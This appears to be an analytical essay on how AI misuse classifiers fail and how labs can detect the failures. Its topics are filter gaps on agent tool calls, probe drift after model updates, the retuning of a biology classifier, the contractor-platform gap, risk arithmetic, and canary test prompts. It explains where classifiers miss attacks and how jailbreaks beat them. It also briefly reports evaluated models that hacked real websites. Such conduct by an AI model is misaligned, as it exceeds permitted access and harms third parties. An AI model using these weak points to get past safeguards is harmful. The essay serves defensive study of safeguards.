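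Filters can also miss harmful requests in languages they weren't trained on. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that in other languages "the quality might vary". A filter still rates text in a language it handles poorly, and the customer can't tell a mistaken "safe" rating from a correct one. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to run their own tests, but they may not know which languages their users will write in.

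When an AI agent opens a file or web page, the contents go into the model, even though they are neither a user's message nor a reply. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, as of June 2026, scanning this text is a preview feature that works only for agents, and only if the customer configures it. An agent's filter settings also completely replace those of the model underneath. In Microsoft's example, a customer sets up violence detection for a model, then builds an agent with its own settings. The filter scans the user's messages and the agent's final answer, but not what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them.

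This leaves a lot unchecked, because an agent can do most of its work through tools and finish with a harmless message such as "Done". Microsoft's troubleshooting advice lists harmful content passing through tool calls as a known symptom. Some preview controls also work on models but have no effect on agents, even though customers can add them to an agent. Someone who read only the list of controls would therefore overestimate the agent's protection.

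### After an update to the main model

Anthropic and Google both use probes, each fitted to the activations of one model. When the company fine-tunes or replaces that model, the same prompt produces different activations, and the old probe may score it differently. A separate classifier mostly avoids this problem because it works on text.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of update to the models. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. After quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending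 on the method.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Probes for harmful requests performed much worse in 36% of cases across all the updates, and in the median case their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. Duan then trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered most of the loss. The models could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the pattern in their activations had shifted from the one the old probes matched.

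How fragile a probe is seems to depend on the model. Duan's probes for refusal held up well, with a large drop in only 8% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same test prompts on another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and found that fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests lowered the probes' AUROC by roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100. Like Duan, it found that quantisation alone does much less damage.

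A company that rechecks only AUROC after each update can miss a serious failure. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 2.5 gives three harmless prompts scores of 0, 1 and 2, and three harmful ones scores of 3, 4 and 5. It makes no mistakes. If an update lowers every score by 2, the harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and only one of them is still above the threshold. Recall falls from 100% to 33%, but AUROC stays at 1 because every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one.

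Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real models. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates. The table shows four of the tests.

| Update | False positives, new rate ÷ old | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
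| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 2.5 | 1.0 | 74% | 70% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, in the worst case rising from 1% to 15%. The probes also caught more harmful prompts in these cases, so this kind of drift annoys users but doesn't help attackers. Only the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2 made a probe much more permissive, halving its recall while its AUROC barely changed. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

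The Mistral failure would be hard to notice because false positives, which a company can easily measure, fell to about a twentieth of their old rate. Staff might conclude that the update had improved the probe. After the Qwen update, recall fell by almost five points but false positives stayed the same, so staff would have had even less reason to investigate.

Shire and Kim used simple probes on fairly small open models, and one failure in 18 is far too few to estimate how often such failures happen at a large lab. The Mistral update also changed how the model handles long text, so retraining may not be the only cause. Eight of the ten cases with more false positives came from updates that turned a raw text predictor into a chat model. Companies rarely make such a large change to a deployed model.

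A classifier's confidence doesn't give much warning either, since average confidence can look normal when the classifier has almost completely failed. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), researchers simulated model updates by shifting the numbers that safety classifiers take as input. After shifts of around 1% to 2%, average confidence was still 70% to 75%, but balanced accuracy, which counts harmful and harmless examples equally, could drop to between 50% and 55%. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers expect real updates to do more damage than their simulated ones. Shire and Kim's results suggest otherwise, at least for the updates they tried, since AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

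### How one stage can hide the other's failure

Because the second stage of a two-stage system checks only what the first passes on, the system's overall recall is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the first stage's recall and $r_2$ is the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges it receives. If $r_1$ is 0.99 and $r_2$ is 0.95, the system catches 94% of harmful exchanges. Now suppose an update to the main model cuts the first stage's recall to 0.80. The system catches only 76%. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, it used to miss about 60 and now misses 240.

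The second stage's measured recall stays at 95%, or may even rise, because the missing exchanges never reach it. The first stage will probably lose the least obvious exchanges, which the second stage is also most likely to miss. In this example, the first stage used to send 990 harmful exchanges to the second stage and now sends 800. If the second stage had been catching only 80% of the 190 that are now missing, its recall on the remaining 800 is almost 99%. A manager who saw the second stage's recall rise from 95% to 99% would think protection had improved, although overall recall had dropped to 79%.

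Counting the exchanges that reach the second stage might not reveal a fall in recall. If there are a million exchanges a day and 100 are harmful, a probe that passes on 5.5% sends about 55,000 to the second stage. When its recall falls from 99% to 80%, it passes on 19 fewer harmful exchanges, too few to notice in a total of 55,000. If the update also lowered the scores of harmless prompts, as in the Mistral case, the total would drop sharply. Staff could notice that, but they would still have to find out whether the drop came from a change in the probe or in the users.

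In Anthropic's production system, the final decision also depends on the probe's score. If a model update lowered the probe's scores, fewer exchanges would reach the second stage, and those that did would have lower combined scores. Recall could therefore fall further than in a system with independent stages. If staff tested the combined system on the updated model, the failure could also be easier to find, because recall would fall at the second stage too.

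### When users ask different things

Recall can fall even if nobody changes the model or the classifier, because the mix of attacks can change. Kramár and colleagues found that Google's selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26% of attacks in which a conversation started innocently and became malicious over several turns. If such conversations make up 10% of attacks at launch and the rest are short, the probe's recall is about 90%. If their share grows to 60%, recall drops to about 81%. The company's original tests would not show the drop, because they contain the old mix.

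The same probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, did better, missing 21% of the disguised attacks and 14% of the multi-turn ones. But it flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, compared with the probe's 7%. No classifier in the study was best on every kind of prompt. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the researchers suspect some examples were mislabelled, but the differences between kinds of prompt are large.

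Harmful requests also change when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. A more capable model attracts people with longer and more complicated tasks. Researchers also publish new techniques, and a constitution written in January can't mention one published in June. The classifier may still recognise the technique because it resembles something in its training data, but the lab has to test the classifier to find out.

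A change in what ordinary users ask about can weaken a classifier indirectly. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. If security questions grew from 1% to 5% of harmless traffic, the probe's false positive rate would rise by almost a third, from about 0.76% to 1%, with no change to the probe itself. Staff would be tempted to respond to the complaints by raising the threshold, which would let more harmful requests through.

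### Adjustments to reduce false positives

Companies often set a higher threshold and accept that the classifier will miss more harmful requests, because nearly all their users are harmless. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they treated a rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts as equally bad as a rise of ten percentage points in missed attacks. This weighting may be reasonable for cyberattacks, where most individual requests do limited damage, but it would be much harder to defend for biological weapons.

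An administrator may also lower protection by mistake. By default, Microsoft's filters block text of medium or high severity, but customers can change this threshold. In Microsoft's June 2026 documentation for Foundry, the "Low" setting flags everything from low severity upwards, and "High" flags only the most severe content. But the documentation wrongly describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive, so an administrator who picks "High" to get the strictest filtering will get the least protection.

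A company can also retrain the classifier, which may reduce false positives without lowering recall. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether retraining has done this, as with the retuning of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

### Retuning Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a precise classifier takes time to build. By using a very broad classifier, Anthropic could release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier.

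The broad classifier blocked people who wanted help understanding their symptoms, interpreting lab results or learning biology. It also hindered doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Anthropic seems to have adjusted it early on. When Understanding AI repeated the question "What is protein?" shortly after launch, Fable 5 answered it normally, although the classifier may have been inconsistent.

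For the August update, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised constitution. Anthropic's diagram of the change arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with a safety margin next to the dual-use requests. The classifier blocks requests in this margin even though they are very likely harmless, and the update made the margin narrower. The new classifier still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and sends those requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

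In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic did not publish a recall figure for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of that content the new classifier misses.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,480 for harmless requests. If the new one still catches all 20 harmful requests, the total is 1,500, a drop of 85%. If it catches only ten, the total is 1,490, a drop of 85.1%. Anthropic would report both as "about 85%".

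The launch version probably had very high recall, since a classifier that blocks almost all biology will also block most requests about biological weapons. Narrowing it could easily lower recall, unless the retraining also made the classifier better at recognising disguised requests. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which is a reason to keep a wide safety margin, since a well-disguised request is likely to fall inside it.

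There is no public sign that the update weakened protection against serious attackers. It mainly unblocked everyday health and educational questions, while a weapons project would need help with professional topics that remain blocked. This makes a large loss of recall less likely, but the argument relies on the rules Anthropic wrote, which a trained classifier doesn't always follow. Cunningham and colleagues gave better evidence for an earlier system by publishing both its refusal rate and the number of vulnerabilities red teamers found. Anthropic could have done the same, or compared the old and new classifiers on the kinds of test sets it used for Opus 4.

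For a while after a retuning like this, staff also can't treat a drop in fallbacks as a warning sign. They expect a large drop, so if a bug in the new version caused some of it, they would probably count that as improvement too.

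## How a lapse changes the risk of misuse

A lapse in a classifier harms nobody unless someone uses it. That person has to want a weapon, discover the unguarded route, get enough help before the company closes it, and then carry out the rest of the attack. The expected number of extra attacks from one lapse is roughly a product:

$$\Delta A = N \times m \times d \times w \times (s_1 - s_0) \times b$$

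The table defines the symbols and gives a worked example. All the values are invented, although the first matches the number of contractors in Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $N$ | People who can use the gap | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $m$ | Share of them who want to make a weapon | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| $d$ | Chance that such a person discovers the gap | 20% | 0.01 |
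| $w$ | Chance that the gap then stays open long enough | 50% | 0.005 |
| $s_1 - s_0$ | Rise in their chance of making the weapon, from 1% to 3% | 2 points | 0.0001 |
| $b$ | Chance that no later barrier stops the attack | 10% | 0.00001 |

The result is about one chance in 100,000 that the lapse leads to an attack. Even a chance this small can matter. Anthropic writes in its August 2026 risk report, as quoted by thezvi, that a 1% yearly probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that estimate, one such event would cause at least $10 trillion in damage, and one chance in 100,000 of it would mean at least $100 million in expected damage. Most attacks with known weapons would do far less damage than a pandemic, so this figure is closer to a worst case.

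The term $s_1 - s_0$ is the uplift, and its size depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic compared attackers who have AI with attackers who have only the tools of 2023. In 2026, someone who can't get help from Claude can try another company's model. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says openly available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If this were true of biology, a lapse on a Claude model would add very little uplift, but the post makes the claim in a discussion of hacking and offers no test of it.

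A longer gap also makes it more likely that an attacker who finds it has time to finish. If a project needs $L$ weeks of help, the gap lasts $T$ weeks, and the attacker discovers it at a random moment, the chance that enough time remains is $(T-L)/T$. For an eight-week project, a 16-week gap gives the 50% in the table and a 48-week gap gives 83%. A gap shorter than eight weeks gives zero, so by this reasoning a two-hour outage is nearly harmless.

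thezvi doubts that help has to last for weeks. Someone may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and a single exchange might solve them. Anthropic argues that the model's poor strategic judgement limits what anyone can get from one exchange, but as thezvi points out, the attacker may already have a strategy and lack only a specific piece of knowledge. Short outages would then carry some risk too. This seems plausible for a trained biologist and much less so for a beginner, who will probably run into one problem after another.

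Anthropic has published estimates of this kind for novel weapons, but not for any particular lapse. According to thezvi, it estimates that a given well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and that the resulting weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used or accidentally released. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit if it assumed about ten such groups.

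The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, although the range at each step looked fairly modest by itself. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of use, since there have been accidental releases before. thezvi also notes that an attempt's chance of success isn't fixed, because it depends on how much AI helps. The same problem affects the invented example, where nobody knows $m$ to within a factor of ten.

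### People who go looking for the gap

The multiplication is valid only if would-be attackers are spread randomly among the people with access, but a determined attacker can apply for contractor work. If 100 people worldwide were seriously trying to make a biological weapon, and each had a 1% chance of getting a contractor job and discovering that no classifier blocks the answers, an average of one would find the gap, compared with 0.01 in the table. With the other values unchanged, the chance of an attack would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

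The risk from this kind of attacker depends on how hard it is to get a contractor job, not on how common bad intent is among contractors. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got such a job.

However, even Anthropic did not know about this gap, so it is unlikely that anyone took a contractor job specifically to avoid the classifiers. An attacker might still have wanted a red-teaming job as cover for asking dangerous questions, and would then have learned about the gap from the model's answers. The contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key also show that some people on these platforms test what they can access.

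Attackers can also find an unguarded route by accident. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned their code for keys and passwords. In several break-ins, members of the group stole the victims' AI keys, and an attacker used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The criminals wanted money and had no apparent interest in biology, but anyone who collects keys on this scale could get one from a customer whose classifier is off.

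Multiplying averages causes a further error, because the people most likely to find a gap are probably also the most likely to succeed with it. Suppose nine of ten would-be attackers each have a 1% chance of finding the gap and, if they find it, a 1% chance of using it to make a weapon. For the tenth, the chances are 50% and 20%. The averages across the ten are 5.9% and 2.9%, and multiplying them gives an expected total of 0.017 weapons. The correct total is 0.101, about six times as many, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth person.

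### What beating the classifier costs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic made one for misuse in its 2025 safeguards report. It saw no sound way to quantify the risk, so it set a qualitative goal: to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone get such a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. Anthropic argued that beating the classifiers takes a lot of time and skill and often leaves the attacker with worse answers, though it did not claim that nobody could beat them.

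Most of the numbers come from the public challenge on chemical weapons, where the four successful participants needed an average of 50 hours and the fastest needed about 33. Even with a method that had worked on seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours. If a project needs 36 answers, and the first eight take the average 50 hours and each later one takes three, the attacker has to spend about 134 hours on jailbreaking alone.

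A real attacker might need longer than the participants did, because an attacker would not have the automatic grader that rated the participants' answers. On the sixth question, the participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Their answers were also incomplete. Across the eight questions, they contained on average about 69% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards, although Anthropic notes that participants usually stopped once they had a passing score.

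The estimate could also be too high. Anthropic's deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and were tuned for fewer false positives. An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else also saves most of the time it takes to develop one, which is why Anthropic treated publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat.

Failed attempts take time and also leave evidence. If a classifier has a recall of $r$ and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs an average of $1/(1-r)$ attempts per answer, and all but the last trigger a flag. At a recall of 95%, that is 20 attempts and 19 flags per answer, so 36 answers would leave 684 flags on the account. At 50%, they would leave 36. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once will often work again, but a weaker classifier still gives the company fewer chances to notice the attacker.

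Without the classifier, the argument no longer holds, because an old jailbreak is enough to get past the model's refusals. In the product, the classifier's absence raises $d$, because more people will get through, and $s_1$, because they get better help. It also raises $w$, because without flags staff have less reason to investigate and close the gap.

Besides public jailbreaks, Anthropic's safety case covered attackers who avoid the classifiers by making their own jailbreak, getting a private one from someone else, exploiting a trusted user's exemption or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic judged all of these unlikely. The executive summary's list of threats does not include a platform that Anthropic left unguarded by mistake. The contractor gap began the same month Anthropic published the safety case, so the argument was incomplete from the start, even if every measurement in it was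 right.

### How much the exposed models could help

A model's capabilities limit how much harm a lapse can allow. Anthropic's contractor gap began with the release of Claude Opus 4, and two months before the gap ended, Anthropic named Opus 4.6 as its most capable model. Because Anthropic uses contractors' judgements to train its models, the contractors probably had access to most of the models from this period, and perhaps to unreleased versions.

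The evidence on how much the early models could help is mixed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between language models and the internet.

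Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out in a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and saw no sign that Claude helped. The groups with and without Claude both did surprisingly well, which suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed. But the trial was too small, and its procedures too basic, to reveal much either way. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

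The best laboratory evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices that tested models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core task, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial rules out very little, though taken alone it suggests that AI did not help. By a rough calculation, the AI group's true completion rate could be anywhere from about nine percentage points lower than the internet-only group's to about six points higher, which would be nearly double.

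The researchers also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical individual task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI lowered the chance of success or raised it substantially. Small effects could compound over a long project. If someone had to complete three tasks in a row and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range from 0.4 to 18.

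Anthropic's August risk report cites a study of 2025 models, presumably this trial, that found 1.42-fold uplift. The blogger thezvi is not very worried by uplift of that size, since AI will speed up almost all intellectual work. Tenfold acceleration worries thezvi more, and people becoming able to do something they couldn't do at all before is the biggest worry. A ratio can't express that last case because the starting chance is zero, so the product uses the difference $s_1 - s_0$.

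The trial provides little evidence about newer models. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, although it placed the model below CB-2. thezvi thinks that the card contains strong evidence of uplift, and that Anthropic partly explained it away by citing the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, launched with a near-total block on biology, which suggests that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

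| Lapse | Exposed models | Duration | Evidence about their help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor platforms without classifiers | Probably Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Eleven months | Better plans with Opus 4; no clear benefit in the laboratory with mid-2025 models |
| Key stolen by contractors | Mythos Preview, among others | About two weeks for Mythos Preview | Probably past CB-1; saves experts substantial time |
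| Hypothetical lapse on Fable 5 | Same weights as Mythos 5 | Unknown | Significant help even for well-resourced groups |

The stolen key gave access to a much more capable model than the contractor gap did at first, but only a few people had the key, and two weeks is a short time for a weapons project. The risk would have been more serious if the key had leaked to an experienced group, because the group could have asked the model about the few problems its members could not solve themselves.

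### Biological misuse that Anthropic has observed

Some people try to use Claude for dangerous biology. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDBO, unnamed actors tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and someone asked for help making a virus more harmful.

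One case involved chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the research was meant to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. He was concerned because a military institution was doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

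This case involves a military institute, which has trained staff and laboratories and can do a lot without Claude, whereas the usual picture of CB-1 is a beginner who needs help with every step. thezvi reports that Anthropic expects AI to make little difference to well-resourced groups that want known weapons, because they could already make them. thezvi objects that making the work much easier still matters. This seems right, because a group that could make a weapon in principle may not bother if it takes ten years.

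The case also makes $m$ harder to estimate. The formula divides people into those who want a weapon and those who don't, but even after investigating, Anthropic could not tell which group this user belonged to. Even if it could, the threat report would not give a rate of misuse, because it describes only the most notable of the cases Anthropic caught. Anthropic would probably catch fewer cases on a route that logs no flags.

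None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers older models such as Opus 4 well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist such work. This is reassuring about the first months of the contractor gap, but it is more confident than the company's judgement at the time. In 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, and its own planning trials supported that concern. Both statements may be right, since altering a virus in a professional laboratory is a different task from making a known weapon as a beginner.

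### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to *CB Threat Models*, it gave the more capable Mythos Preview the same rating, relying partly on the classifiers. In August, it changed the February rating to "low", and thezvi describes Anthropic's current assessment of biological risk as low but not negligible.

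Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the contractor gap itself raised real-world risk, so the new rating may look inconsistent. Its stated reason is that other unknown gaps now seem more likely. An invented calculation shows how this works. Say Anthropic was 80% confident that its checks for gaps were good, which would leave a 10% chance of a gap like this one, and gave 20% to the checks being poor, which would make the chance 90%. After the discovery, the probability that the checks are poor rises to

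$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

A gap that harmed nobody can still be good evidence of danger elsewhere. Anthropic has closed this gap, which lowers the present risk, but any gaps it hasn't found remain open.

The change is hard to interpret because, as thezvi complains, there is no strict definition separating very low, low and medium risk. Anthropic might have moved its estimate by a factor of two or a factor of fifty. In the same report, it also raised its rating for misaligned AI behaviour from "very low" to "low", though it said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. In both cases, the higher label seems to reflect lower confidence in the assessment more than evidence of harm.

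There is a good case for calling the risk from the contractor gap low. Very few people want to make these weapons, and anyone who does still has to obtain materials, master the laboratory work and avoid detection. The early models had no clear effect in the only large laboratory trial. The search of stored conversations found no clear misuse, and most conversations were short. thezvi also finds "low" reasonable for now, because there are many barriers and most people who could do terrible things don't.

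The counterargument is that nearly all of this reassurance concerns the average contractor. The search was weakest for a careful person in a red-teaming job, and the trial tested novices with models that were already outdated by the end of the gap. thezvi adds that having to correct one rating suggests there may be more errors. Since a successful attack could do enormous damage, even a small error in the estimated probability would matter.

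A rating of "low" still seems about right for the contractor gap, mainly because there are so few potential attackers and little evidence that the earlier models helped them much in a laboratory. That rating would be harder to defend for an equally large and long gap on Fable 5. If, in the invented example, the stronger model raised the chance of making a weapon from 1% to 10%, while the older one raised it only to 3%, the gap would add four and a half times as many expected attacks. The number would rise further if the model's reputation attracted more people who wanted to misuse it.

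## How lapses are found

Accidents and outsiders revealed several of the lapses described above. An outside tip led Anthropic to the contractors with the API key, and the deletion of many computing jobs led it to the unmonitored agents. thezvi points to a similar case in the company's own evaluations, where models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

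Three incidents in 141,006 runs are very hard to find by looking for damage. If each incident took up one run, someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Checking whether the test environment could reach the internet would have taken only one run. Likewise, checking that a classifier works is usually far quicker than finding the misuse it let through.

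### Counting flags

The cheapest check is to count the flags on each route and raise an alarm when they stop. On the contractor platforms, this might have worked within days. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's later search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The gap lasted about 335 days, which makes an average of 3.6 a day. If flags arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day, the chance of getting none for $t$ days is

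$$P(\text{no flags}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The chance that a working classifier goes three days without a flag on this route is about 2 in 100,000. A company that monitored 200 equally busy routes and raised an alarm after three days without a flag would get only one or two false alarms a year.

In practice, flags come in bunches. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 1,135 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming exercises. A team that spends an afternoon asking dangerous questions might produce dozens of flags and then none for weeks. If flags came in batches of 20, the chance of seeing none for three days would be 58%, and the company would have to wait 60 days for the same confidence.

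The calculation also assumes that a live classifier would flag exchanges as often as the later search did, but it might have flagged far more. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of customers' traffic. At that rate, the 133 million contractor exchanges would have produced about 200 flags a day, so even two hours without a flag would have been suspicious, at least during working hours.

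Most importantly, someone has to expect the route to produce flags. The contractor platforms had never produced any, so Anthropic would have had to estimate how many to expect from the flag rates on other routes and the platforms' traffic, which averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day.

A classifier that still runs but misses harmful exchanges is much harder to catch by counting flags. Suppose a million exchanges a day pass through a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and ten of them are harmful. The classifier raises about 1,010 flags, of which nine or ten are correct. If it stops flagging harmful exchanges but keeps the same false positive rate, it still raises about 1,000. Random variation typically moves the daily total by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so nobody would notice a drop of ten.

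With about six weeks of data, the missing flags would add up to twice the random variation, but only if the number of false alarms stays steady to well within 1%. A single news story can push it outside that range. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In tests on hundreds of invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. When events in the Middle East later put nuclear weapons in the news, the live classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

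The test result is weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than it looks. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, and since its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false positives among those 80, the true false positive rate on prompts of that kind could be nearly 4%, at 95% confidence.

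Reading the flagged exchanges reveals more than counting them. In the invented example, staff who read all 1,010 would normally find nine or ten that were actually harmful. After a total failure they would find none, which would otherwise happen by chance only about once in 13,000 days. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 34 hours a day, but a language model could do most of it. Anthropic has a tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context allowed it to correctly classify the Middle East conversations as harmless.

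Partial failures are still hard to see this way. If recall falls from 95% to 70%, staff will find about seven harmful exchanges a day instead of nine or ten. They don't know how many harmful requests arrived, so they can't tell whether the classifier has got worse or fewer people are making such requests.

### Test prompts with known answers

The company can avoid this problem by sending its own harmful requests. Staff write prompts that the classifier should flag, send them regularly through every live route, and record which ones it flags. Because they know how many they sent, the share flagged is a direct estimate of the classifier's recall on prompts of that kind, regardless of what real users send.

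The table continues the invented example, with 50 test prompts a day added to the ordinary traffic.

| State of the classifier | Daily flags from a million exchanges | Flags from 50 test prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working, with 95% recall | 1,010 | 47 or 48 |
| Weakened, with 70% recall | 1,007 | 35 |
| Running, but missing every harmful exchange | 1,000 | 0 |
| Not running | 0 | 0 |

A healthy classifier will let through two or three of the 50 prompts on average. If the company raises the alarm whenever eight or more get through, and each prompt has an independent 5% chance of doing so, about 0.3% of runs will produce a false alarm, or roughly one a year with daily tests. Once recall has fallen to 70%, an average of 15 will get through, and more than 99% of runs will set off the alarm. The same fall would reduce the flags from live traffic by only two or three a day.

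Smaller declines take longer to find. If recall falls to 90%, one run has only a 12% chance of setting off the alarm. But a week of daily runs with new prompts would test 350 prompts, and about 35 would get through instead of the usual 17 or 18. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

A few prompts that should be flagged are enough to reveal a route with no classifier, because a classifier with 95% recall would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. If Anthropic ran tests like these in 2025, they can't have included the contractor platforms, or the gap there would hardly have lasted a week.

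If a lab tests a classifier with the same 50 prompts every day, even one newly missed prompt is a sign that something has changed, because an unchanged classifier should give much the same results each time. But developers tend to fix whatever their tests reveal, and once they have trained the classifier on those 50 prompts, it may keep catching them while missing others. It therefore makes sense to reuse old prompts to notice changes and write new ones to measure recall.

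The prompts also have to include the kinds of request most likely to get through. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed about 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones. A test with 50 short prompts would have shown a respectable recall of about 90%. If ten of the 50 had been very long, about nine of those ten would have got through, enough to set off the alarm on their own. With only two very long prompts in the set, staff might easily have attributed both failures to chance, so they should also check the results for each kind of prompt separately.

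Each test prompt needs the same settings as a real user's request. A test account with ordinary settings would have had a working classifier even while the contractors' accounts did not. Staff also have to check whether a classifier's flag stopped the reply, whether the system logged the exchange, and whether anyone received an alert. Anthropic's early prototype let up to 128 extra tokens through even though the classifier had raised its flag correctly, so a test that checked only the classifier's score would have passed.

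These tests carry a small risk, because the main model may produce a dangerous answer if the classifier fails. Staff can reduce the risk by choosing questions that the classifier should flag but whose answers would be of little use to anyone. They also need to mark the test traffic so that nobody later counts it as misuse, but keep the mark out of anything the classifier reads, because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the tests.

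The nuclear classifier was tested in a similar way by accident. Anthropic's red teamers were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and Anthropic had not told them that the classifier was live. It flagged their prompts, which showed that it was working on real traffic and that its flags reached people who looked at them. The laboratory test had not shown either.

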